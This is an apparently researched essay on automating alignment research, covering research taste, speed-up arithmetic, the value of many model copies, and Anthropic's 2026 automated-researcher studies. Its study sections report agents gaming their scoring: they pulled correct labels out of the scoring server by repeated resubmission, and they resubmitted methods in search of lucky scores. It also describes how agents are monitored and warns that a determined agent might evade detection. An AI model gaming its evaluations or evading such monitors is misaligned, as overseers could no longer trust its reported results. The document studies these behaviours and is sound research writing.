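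The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of weak negative results. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several detectors that failed, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

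The two agents dropped individual ideas too quickly but never abandoned a failing project. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer, which rejected it every time, often for the same reasons human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case their setup had caused the earlier problems. Instead of underspending, this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. It did better at finding a realistic dataset, but it ran too few adequate tests and produced nothing new.

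Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's core team also disclose that they had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely. The verdict probably holds anyway because the papers were so weak. One used a "proof by example", and both exceeded the conference's page limit. A better objection is that the study didn't give a person new to the questions the same six days, while the original authors had spent months. The study therefore shows that the agents fell far short of publishable research, but not how far they fell short of a person working under the same conditions.

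Leike reported in January 2026 that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, have passed the research brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses. He doesn't describe the questions, the marking or the number of attempts. The interview presumably tests whether a candidate can come up with good ideas. Opus 4.8 could do that and still did poor research, which is the kind of mismatch Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn about.

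Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step partway through a research project. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, took an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. It judged the model's step better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview.

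Anthropic warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it chose moments where the person had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, where the person's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, over two thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be weak for a model to beat the researcher more often than not. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, and a model with that record could be very useful as a second opinion when a project is going badly.

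### The line between a coder and a researcher

Some forecasters use research taste to separate two stages of AI progress. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development, defines a "superhuman coder" that completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require research taste, although the forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic expected the first such system to have at least as much of it as a median researcher at a leading company. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, must excel at both choosing and running experiments.

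The *AI 2027* scenario had these milestones arriving within months of each other in 2027. The same forecasters' *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) predicts the full automation of coding, or an "Automated Coder", about three to five years later than their earlier model did. This is in large part because they now expect AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model still treats taste separately from coding and multiplies it by the number of experiments a company can run.

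Taste is singled out because experiments use scarce resources. *TastyBench*, which tries to measure taste by how quickly papers gather citations, quotes the forecast AI 2027, which argues that without better choices of experiment, research would hit "sharply diminishing returns". There would not be enough hardware, and each experiment would take time to finish. But if progress depends on taste multiplied by the number of experiments, a company could in principle make up for poor taste by running far more experiments.

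### More ideas in place of better ones

Leike proposes that if models lack taste, developers could let them try many things, most of which a better researcher would have skipped, then filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents made rapid progress on a problem with an automatic score. It similarly suggests that agents that can run many cheap experiments might "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise take very good taste.

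As an invented example, this would work if a person's ideas cost $5,000 each to test and one in five works, while an AI's ideas cost $200 each to test and one in fifty works.

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that work | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| Cost of one test | $5,000 | $200 |
| Cost of one success | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of accepted ideas that are real | 83% | 29% |

The AI's taste is ten times worse, but each of its successes costs less than half as much. The last row adds an imperfect check, which accepts every idea that works and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 ideas from the person, it accepts 20 that work and 4 that don't. Out of 100 from the AI, it accepts 2 that work and about 5 that don't, so most of the AI's accepted ideas don't work. To make the AI's accepted ideas as reliable as the person's, the check could accept only about 0.4% of the AI's ideas that don't work.

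Leike's answer is replication, which works very well if each repeat is an independent test. Running every accepted idea through the same check again would raise the share of the AI's accepted results that are real from 29% to about 89%, with only 7% more checks. But a comment under *Alignment is not solved* argues that closely related models will tend to make the same mistakes, and that no independent group will be there to catch them. If half of the wrongly accepted ideas passed because of a flaw in the test itself, such as a benchmark that the method can game, they would pass every time. One replication would then raise the share to only about 44%, and further ones would hardly raise it.

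A laboratory could instead pay for a more careful check of everything that passes. The AI produces more false successes for each real one, so checking costs more per real success for the AI than for the person. With the numbers above, the AI loses its price advantage once a reliable check costs more than about $6,700 per idea. In alignment, the careful check may require a senior researcher's time, which the plan was supposed to save.

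Such checks fail in practice. In Anthropic's experiment, some agents gamed the score, though the researchers caught them, and the best method gave no significant improvement when they tried it on a production model. People can also be poor judges of research ideas. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had an AI write 40 research proposals, picked the two they considered best, and entered them in a selection round for an Anthropic research programme without telling the judges that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74, a respectable result against professional researchers' proposals, and the other came last.

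Relying on volume also requires cheap tests. Wang and colleagues observe that research agents can already propose more experiments than anyone can afford to run. If the AI in the example had to spend $5,000 on each test, as the person does, a success would cost $250,000. The money also has to be spent on the right tests. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had plenty of budget left to start over but didn't.

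So trying many ideas can replace taste where tests are easy to run and hard to game, and Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. That would still be progress, but evaluating ideas also takes judgment. Designing a test that a bad idea can't pass is one of the skills at which the agents did worst.

### Whether time measures importance

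Leike's second argument doesn't require AI to have any taste. He says taste-based decisions take up only a very small fraction of the time his team spends on alignment research, so people could keep making them while AI does the machine learning engineering, and the team would get much more done. Anthropic makes a similar case for AI research in general. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that original insights as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart.

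A researcher who spends 5% of her time choosing projects could direct up to 20 times as many if AI did the rest of her work instantly. Leike's 99% standard rests on the same arithmetic.

The hours spent on a decision are a poor measure of how much depends on it. A doctoral student may choose a topic in an afternoon and then work on it for three years. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), some researchers' descriptions of their work suggested that AI agents might soon automate half of their hours, but one participant cautioned that the overall effect could be much larger or smaller than that share implied.

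In the example of the person and the AI, suppose people keep choosing the ideas, which is 5% of the work, and AI runs the experiments. The team can then test up to 20 times as many ideas, of which one in five works. If the AI also chooses the ideas, that limit disappears, but only one idea in fifty works. The AI would have to test more than 200 times as many ideas as the original team to find more that work than it would with people choosing.

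The fraction of a researcher's time spent choosing will not stay small either. It is small today partly because everything else takes so long, and if AI did the rest instantly, choosing would be the whole job. Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. People who have to choose 20 times as often, from a longer list and with less time spent on each experiment, may also choose worse, because much of their taste came from doing the slow work themselves.

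## Speed, copies and cost

Suppose an AI system's research judgment improves until its answers to research questions are about as good as an expert's. The system may produce each answer fifty times faster than the expert could, and a company may run thousands of copies at once. Anyone who read a single answer would call the system human-level, but it is less clear what to call thousands of copies working at that speed.

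In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a machine could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

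The bootstrapping plan is meant to postpone only quality superintelligence. Each system's thinking stays near the level people can judge, and the extra work comes from running many copies at high speed. With enough speed and enough copies, a "roughly human-level" researcher would already be a superintelligence of Bostrom's other two kinds, speed and collective. Bostrom also argues that any one of the three kinds could eventually build the others, and bootstrapping relies on a similar idea.

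### Why not hire a person?

Some critics of Leike's plan have objected that a company that needs one human-level researcher can hire a person. An AI that matched that person in every way, including speed and cost, would add one person's work to the field and bring new risks. The plan's value therefore has to come from how the AI differs from a person.

Leike would probably agree. He told Filan that recruiting AI scales much better than recruiting people, because a company only has to buy more processors. He also said that if AI began to improve very quickly, alignment would need automated researchers doing "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week" to keep up.

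The same critics also argue that developers might reasonably trust one human-level system, because it couldn't do much harm at human speed with people watching, but that this reasoning doesn't extend to ten thousand copies. If one copy could find a serious security flaw every two months, ten thousand could find up to 5,000 a month. One reply is that more copies produce more work, not better work, just as ten copies of GPT-3 never matched GPT-4. That seems right about quality, but an attacker with 5,000 ordinary security flaws to exploit wouldn't need one that takes exceptional skill to find.

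Cost also matters, but hourly rates can be misleading. In Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour. A human researcher who costs her employer, say, $500,000 a year costs about $250 per working hour. At those rates, the agents are cheaper if they achieve more than about a tenth as much per hour as she does. If they can't finish a task at all, their low hourly rate doesn't make them cheaper for that task. An employer can also add more agents as long as there are chips to run them, but can't quickly hire a thousand more experienced alignment researchers at any salary.

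### How copies differ from a team

A new copy of a model can start work as soon as a processor is free, with everything the model learned in training. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000.

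If each of those agents had done as much as a person working around the clock, they would have supplied about 5 million hours of work a week, or 2,500 working years. That matches the "thousands of years" that Leike hoped for. Anthropic's research did not speed up nearly that much, so the number of agents is a poor measure of research labour. The count may include agents that are waiting for a test to finish or checking another agent's code.

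Copies start with the same knowledge, but they don't automatically share what they learn afterwards. If one copy discovers that a dataset is faulty, the others find out only if it writes this down somewhere they will read it, or if developers include it in later training. Copies have an advantage over people because a good note can reach all of them almost at once.

Copies also share blind spots, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right. They may waste effort by having the same ideas, too. If a model can think of 200 approaches to a problem and each copy picks one at random, a hundred copies will try about 79 different approaches, and a thousand will try about 199. The next nine thousand copies can add only one more. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar argument about AI research in general, and predicts more loss and repetition as companies put more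 agents on a problem.

Leike is more optimistic about variety. He argues that models are on average more creative than people, because a model is trained on the whole range of what people have written and can draw on more of it than any individual or small group can. This could make the pool of ideas much larger than 200, but the copies would still repeat one another because some ideas will be much more likely than others. Developers could reduce the repetition by giving the copies different instructions or using models from different companies, though copying would then lose some of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

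Large numbers of agents also weaken the original reason for staying near human level, which was that people could supervise the work. According to Mint, Anthropic passes every agent's actions through an automatic monitor before they take effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person. A human expert who could fully understand any one of the 30,000 agents would still see almost none of their work.

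### What a partial speed-up is worth

Speeding up one part of a project helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time and AI makes a share a of the work s times faster. That share now takes a/s, and the rest still takes 1 − a. The project's new length is the sum of the two, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI makes 40% of a project 50 times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/50 = 0.608 of its original time, an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for several shares of the work.

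| Share of work accelerated | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 48 | 500 | 1,000 |

Leike estimates that automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks would multiply research output by a hundred or a thousand. Those figures come from the last column, where the AI's part takes no time. If the AI is 50 times faster than a person, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the overall speed-up only from 34 times to 48 times.

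The formula also uses the share of time, while Leike spoke of the share of tasks. The tasks that AI takes over last are likely to be the hardest. If the final 1% of tasks take up 10% of a researcher's time, the overall speedup is at most 10 times, however fast the AI does everything else.

Machine learning researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait. Leike acknowledged that large training runs usually take a few months. For a system that works 50 times faster than a person, waiting one month is comparable to a person waiting more than four years.

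In a hypothetical 100-day project, experiments run for 60 days, researchers spend 35 on planning, coding and analysis, and senior staff spend 5 reviewing the work. If AI did the researchers' 35 days of work instantly, the project would take 65 days, making it about 1.5 times as fast.

In fairness to Leike, he was talking about total output, and a laboratory with many copies can run many projects side by side. In the example, people used to spend 40 days on each project and now spend 5, so the same staff could get through eight times as many. To reach a hundred times as many, they would have to review each project in 0.4 days. (Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck.)

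A hundred times as many projects would also need a hundred times as much computing power for experiments, unless the experiments got smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments already took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of models took 10%. It also cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory whose supply grew at that rate would wait nearly four years for a hundredfold increase.

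AI could ease this limit by making better use of each experiment. For instance, the forecasts Wang and colleagues obtained from Claude Opus 5 could help researchers skip runs that are likely to fail. It is unclear how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this and describe it as inconclusive. Leike's hundredfold gain therefore requires AI to work almost instantly, human review to shrink to almost nothing, and the supply of experiments to grow nearly as fast as the number of projects.

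### Acceleration of whole projects

The speed-ups Anthropic reports are smaller when they cover more of the research process. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days, so Claude was roughly ten times faster on this one task. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

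The gain in overall progress seems to be smaller still. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, tested its unreleased models and interviewed its staff. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. On those central estimates, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

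The uncertainty is large. Researchers were already using AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI would probably show a bigger effect. Even so, the result fits the staff's own estimates surprisingly well. By the speed-up formula, making 60% of the work four times faster would make the work as a whole about 1.8 times faster.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes a more cautious estimate from Anthropic, which said that doubling overall progress in this way would require a productivity gain roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research reads this as a 40-fold acceleration of the staff's work and thinks about fivefold would be enough.

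A small difference in assumptions could explain the large gap between the two estimates. In the simple formula, a fivefold gain doubles progress if it applies to 63% of the work. If the gain applies to only 51%, it must be 40-fold to double progress, and if it applies to less than half, no gain is large enough. Finding out which parts of research AI does not speed up is therefore more useful than measuring precisely how much it speeds up the rest.

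These figures describe a single step, in which AI helps people improve the next model. The better model may then help more with the one after that. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster without more human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs.

They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

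- how strongly extra research effort improves algorithms, which they put at about 1;
- how much extra research effort comes from one more point on the index;
- how strongly better algorithms raise the index, which they put at about 6.5 (so that tripling the algorithms' efficiency adds about 7 points).

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. That requires the middle quantity to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

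To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported had compounded evenly over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9%. At 15% a point, the same 16 points would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

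Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so even 9% may be too high for the period as a whole. But they also believe each new point is now worth more than earlier ones were, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent rise. A July note on the paper by two of its authors (METR, 2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over those 16 points, but much weaker evidence about the next 16.

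An acceleration could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only one of two algorithms that training requires. As the first algorithm needs less computation, the second accounts for nearly all of what remains, by the same logic as the speed-up formula. The burst of progress then ends unless AI learns to improve the second algorithm too. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

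None of these figures measures alignment research, which may need smaller experiments but more judgment. Leike argues that alignment would gain more from automation than capabilities research because its community is much smaller. This is correct if both fields receive the same number of AI researchers. Adding 1,000 would make a field of 100 people eleven times as large, but a field of 10,000 only 10% larger. If automation instead multiplies both fields by the same factor, their relative sizes don't change.

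The outcome depends on how companies divide their computing power. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the power used for the AI-driven part. Automated research was therefore a little more focused on safety than research as a whole, but most of the copies were still working on other things.

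### Trading level for number

If more agents could always make up for lower capability, a single figure combining the two would be enough to describe an automated researcher. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a model of this kind, in which a company can get the same amount of AI labour from a few very capable agents or many weaker ones. The estimates they cite, which they say are out of date, imply that a one-point gain on the capabilities index is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more agents. At those rates, the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is equivalent to having about 11 to 120 times as many agents.

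Caution is warranted partly because that range is wide and partly because the trade depends on the task. If a system solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, at least one of 22 independent attempts will succeed about 90% of the time. If a program can also reliably recognise the solution, more copies can improve the final answer as well as increase the amount of work done. When no program can check the answer, as in choosing a research question, more copies mostly add wrong answers to sort through.

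Skill level and speed therefore need separate figures. Besides the tasks, experts, budget and success rate, a useful description of an automated alignment researcher would include how long it takes, how many attempts it needs, how many copies run at once, and how much of a whole project those tasks make up. A company that went from 100 copies to 30,000 would need a new safety assessment, even if each copy were as good a researcher as before.

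## Empirical, formal and conceptual alignment research

Running more copies of an AI researcher helps most when somebody can tell which of their results are right. Alignment researchers can check some claims by experiment and others by proof, but for many important ones they can only think hard and argue. An AI could therefore match the experts in one part of the field while nobody knows how good it is in another.

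### Three ways to check a result

Empirical alignment research makes claims that experiments can test. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 study by Betley and others, who trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other researchers can check the result by repeating the training and varying the code.

Formal alignment research deals with claims that a proof can settle. Suppose a mathematician proves that, in a certain class of models, a defender can always find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Other mathematicians can check the proof, and so can a computer if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. But the proof doesn't show that its definition of a backdoor covers what real attackers would build. That is presumably why Carlsmith counts a 2024 attempt by Paul Christiano and others to formalise defence against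 backdoors as conceptual work.

Conceptual alignment research produces claims that are hard to check by experiment or formal proof at the time people have to rely on them. It includes describing new ways that AI could go wrong, clarifying what an "agent" is, and arguing that all the evidence about a new model, taken together, justifies releasing it. A question can move out of this category. People discussed deceptive AI in theory for years, and can now test some of their ideas because some models are capable enough.

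Empirical, formal and conceptual research differ in how people check the work, and all three can require deep thought. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it wouldn't count as conceptual research here, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith also separates two kinds of experimental work. In "number go up" work, researchers mainly check whether a measurement improved. In what he calls normal science, they also have to ask whether the experiment was a good one, what the result means and what to try next. He thinks people have a strong record of judging normal science, because experts in physics or biology usually end up agreeing, but a much weaker record in philosophy, politics and predicting the future. Philosophers often agree about which arguments are good, but much less about which conclusions are true.

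None of this proves that AI will learn conceptual research last. Carlsmith points out that it might come more easily, since it doesn't require waiting for experiments, and he already finds AI better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He worries about whether people could tell good conceptual work from bad.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

An empirical project can include both crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adopts this distinction, which Leike drew in 2024. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

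Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can recognise a picture of a bus without trouble, even though it's difficult to write down exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are those for which human judgment is wrong in a consistent direction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, and a panel of them would have given bad marks to anyone who denied it.

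Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake, but alignment researchers may not get that chance. Someone who designs a more capable model can train it and measure what it does, but nobody can safely put a very powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does any. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Even if every experiment gives clear results, they still have to make a fuzzy judgment about how much those results reveal about the system they care about.

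Work that looks clear-cut can also require fuzzy judgments. An AI that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the test, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report. Each choice is small, but together they can determine whether the model seems safe.

### Carlsmith's two steps

Carlsmith proposes first automating empirical and formal alignment research, which people can check with experiments and proofs. The next step is to do an enormous amount of this research to find out how far people can trust AI with conceptual research.

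He has several reasons to be optimistic about the first step. Experiments on AI run at computer speed, researchers can look inside a model and change it, and many alignment experiments need less computing power than experiments on making models more capable. Companies also want AI that can do biology and physics, where work is similarly hard to judge, so they have a commercial reason to solve that problem.

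In the second step, for example, developers could leave some recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, using AI debates or other forms of scalable oversight. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can see which oversight methods work. Researchers could run similar tests with philosophical arguments that contain a planted mistake, or with forecasts of events that happened after a model's training data ends.

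Automated researchers could also study how models generalise. They would train a model on easy problems, see how it behaves on harder ones that people can still check, and use the results to predict its behaviour on problems that nobody can check. Others could try to infer a model's motives from its internal workings. If people could see that a model was trying its best to do good research, they would have some reason to trust work they couldn't evaluate directly.

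The plan looks circular if people need conceptual breakthroughs to build an AI that can make conceptual breakthroughs. Carlsmith replies that developers may not have to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that the same holds for conceptual alignment research, although he accepts that judging whether the first automated researcher is safe would be partly conceptual.

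The last inference in the second step is a harder problem. Suppose an oversight method works in string theory, cryptography and fifty other fields where the experimenters know the answers. Whether it will also work for a new argument about a superintelligence's motives depends on whether that case resembles the ones in those fields, and no experiment can settle that in advance. A long record of success would be good evidence, much better than anyone has now. But the two steps only reduce the need for human conceptual judgment and don't remove it.

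The plan also depends on the models not deceiving the researchers, for instance by behaving well only when people can check, so Carlsmith wants the automated researchers to work heavily on detecting and preventing such deception.

### The April 2026 study

Anthropic has tested the first step directly, in two experiments with agents it calls automated alignment researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents a small version of a central alignment problem, how people can train an AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model stood in for the people and labelled training examples, making many mistakes. The agents had to find ways to use those labels to train a stronger model well.

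They measured success by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak teacher's score) / (best case − weak teacher's score)

The result is how well the strong model does after training with the agents' method, and the best case is how well it does after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

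On the main task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in another five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent ran its own experiments, sent its predictions to a separate server for scoring, and shared its findings and code with the others.

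This striking result doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher than a person. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were tuning existing methods, while the agents started with those methods and could also invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring and keep whichever happened to do well on that test, which probably inflated their final score.

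One of the agents' unusual methods, which reached a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples. Wen and colleagues call this method "alien", though they could still understand it. Understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have.

People still contributed to the agents' success. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely worded research direction. Without assigned directions, most of the agents quickly settled on the same few approaches, and the agents as a group progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score. Requiring a fixed step-by-step workflow also worsened their results, because it made them run full experiments before they had tested the assumptions behind an idea.

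The researchers tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not used to develop them. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Most known methods scored around 0.2 on these tests, so even the coding result was a clear improvement. The other method worked in mathematics but failed in coding, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

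A trial on a commercial model was less successful. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that had reached 0.78 and used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within random variation. They suspect they used the method badly, because they asked the model only for one-letter answers with no reasoning. The failure fits a pattern they saw elsewhere, in which the agents' ideas exploited features of the particular data and models the ideas were developed on.

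The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. In coding, they ran the programs to see which worked. Agents could extract the correct labels from the scoring server by changing the answer to a single question, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score went up. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

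### The August 2026 study

The second experiment was closer to the everyday work of correcting model behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten common failures and had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and tested it on a small open model in trials of about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents were not allowed to train the model to imitate a more capable one.

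For each failure, the researchers used three to five public benchmarks to measure how much of the gap each method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

| Failure | What the model does | Share of gap closed | Size of larger model used to confirm |
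|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Gives in to a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | 3.7 times |
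| Power seeking | Gains advantages by covert or harmful means | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they still worked on a larger model. Models trained with them did better than the untrained model on almost every failure in Petri, a tool in which an AI acts out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results are stronger evidence than the April study gave that agents can find methods that work beyond the original test. However, even the largest model in the table, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), is small by commercial standards.

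For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which the researchers then implemented for them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running the model at $4 an hour per agent, so five agents would cost about $130 for that time, excluding the processors used for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

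The people never found out how well their ideas had worked, though, and couldn't improve them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and say that picking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the agents' results. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only by random error, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1.3 for the best of six. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities, but a second attempt might have fixed these problems.

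For deception, the agents' advantage depends heavily on the comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human ideas closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. The agents' methods are much better than a typical first draft by an experienced researcher. The study can't show whether the agents would beat a good researcher who had 150 attempts.

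Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, and neither did giving five agents a different idea each. The agents in August began by reading a survey of earlier research, so both groups already had plenty of human guidance, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the one from April. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. The finding suggests that agents don't need a person to choose among known approaches to a well-studied problem, but it provides little evidence about problems with no existing literature.

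This time the researchers had an AI monitor read the code for each method before it ran, and they kept the test questions away from the agents. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods in the final results depended on cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might evade detection more often.

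In the last part of the study, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This looks like a small working example of bootstrapping, with two caveats. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on this particular audit, while Anthropic's full training has to prevent many problems the audit doesn't cover. The two models were also very close in general ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

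Both experiments are what Carlsmith calls "number go up" work, and they are good evidence that agents can do the easiest part of his first step. For normal science, the best evidence is still the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers.

### Concepts inside ordinary experiments

In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, a critic objected to his division on the grounds that empirical research already depends on conceptual thinking. The critic gave an example from brain science, where some sources give about one millisecond as the time cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, and others give about ten. Repeating the experiments would reproduce both numbers. According to the critic, the shorter figure measures how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells, and the people who reported it wrongly assumed that reabsorption cleared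 it away. More data alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, because someone has to suspect that the experiments are measuring something other than reabsorption.

Carlsmith can accept all of this because he defines conceptual research by how people check it, not by the thinking it requires. Once an AI suggests that the chemical is drifting away, scientists can test this with an experiment.

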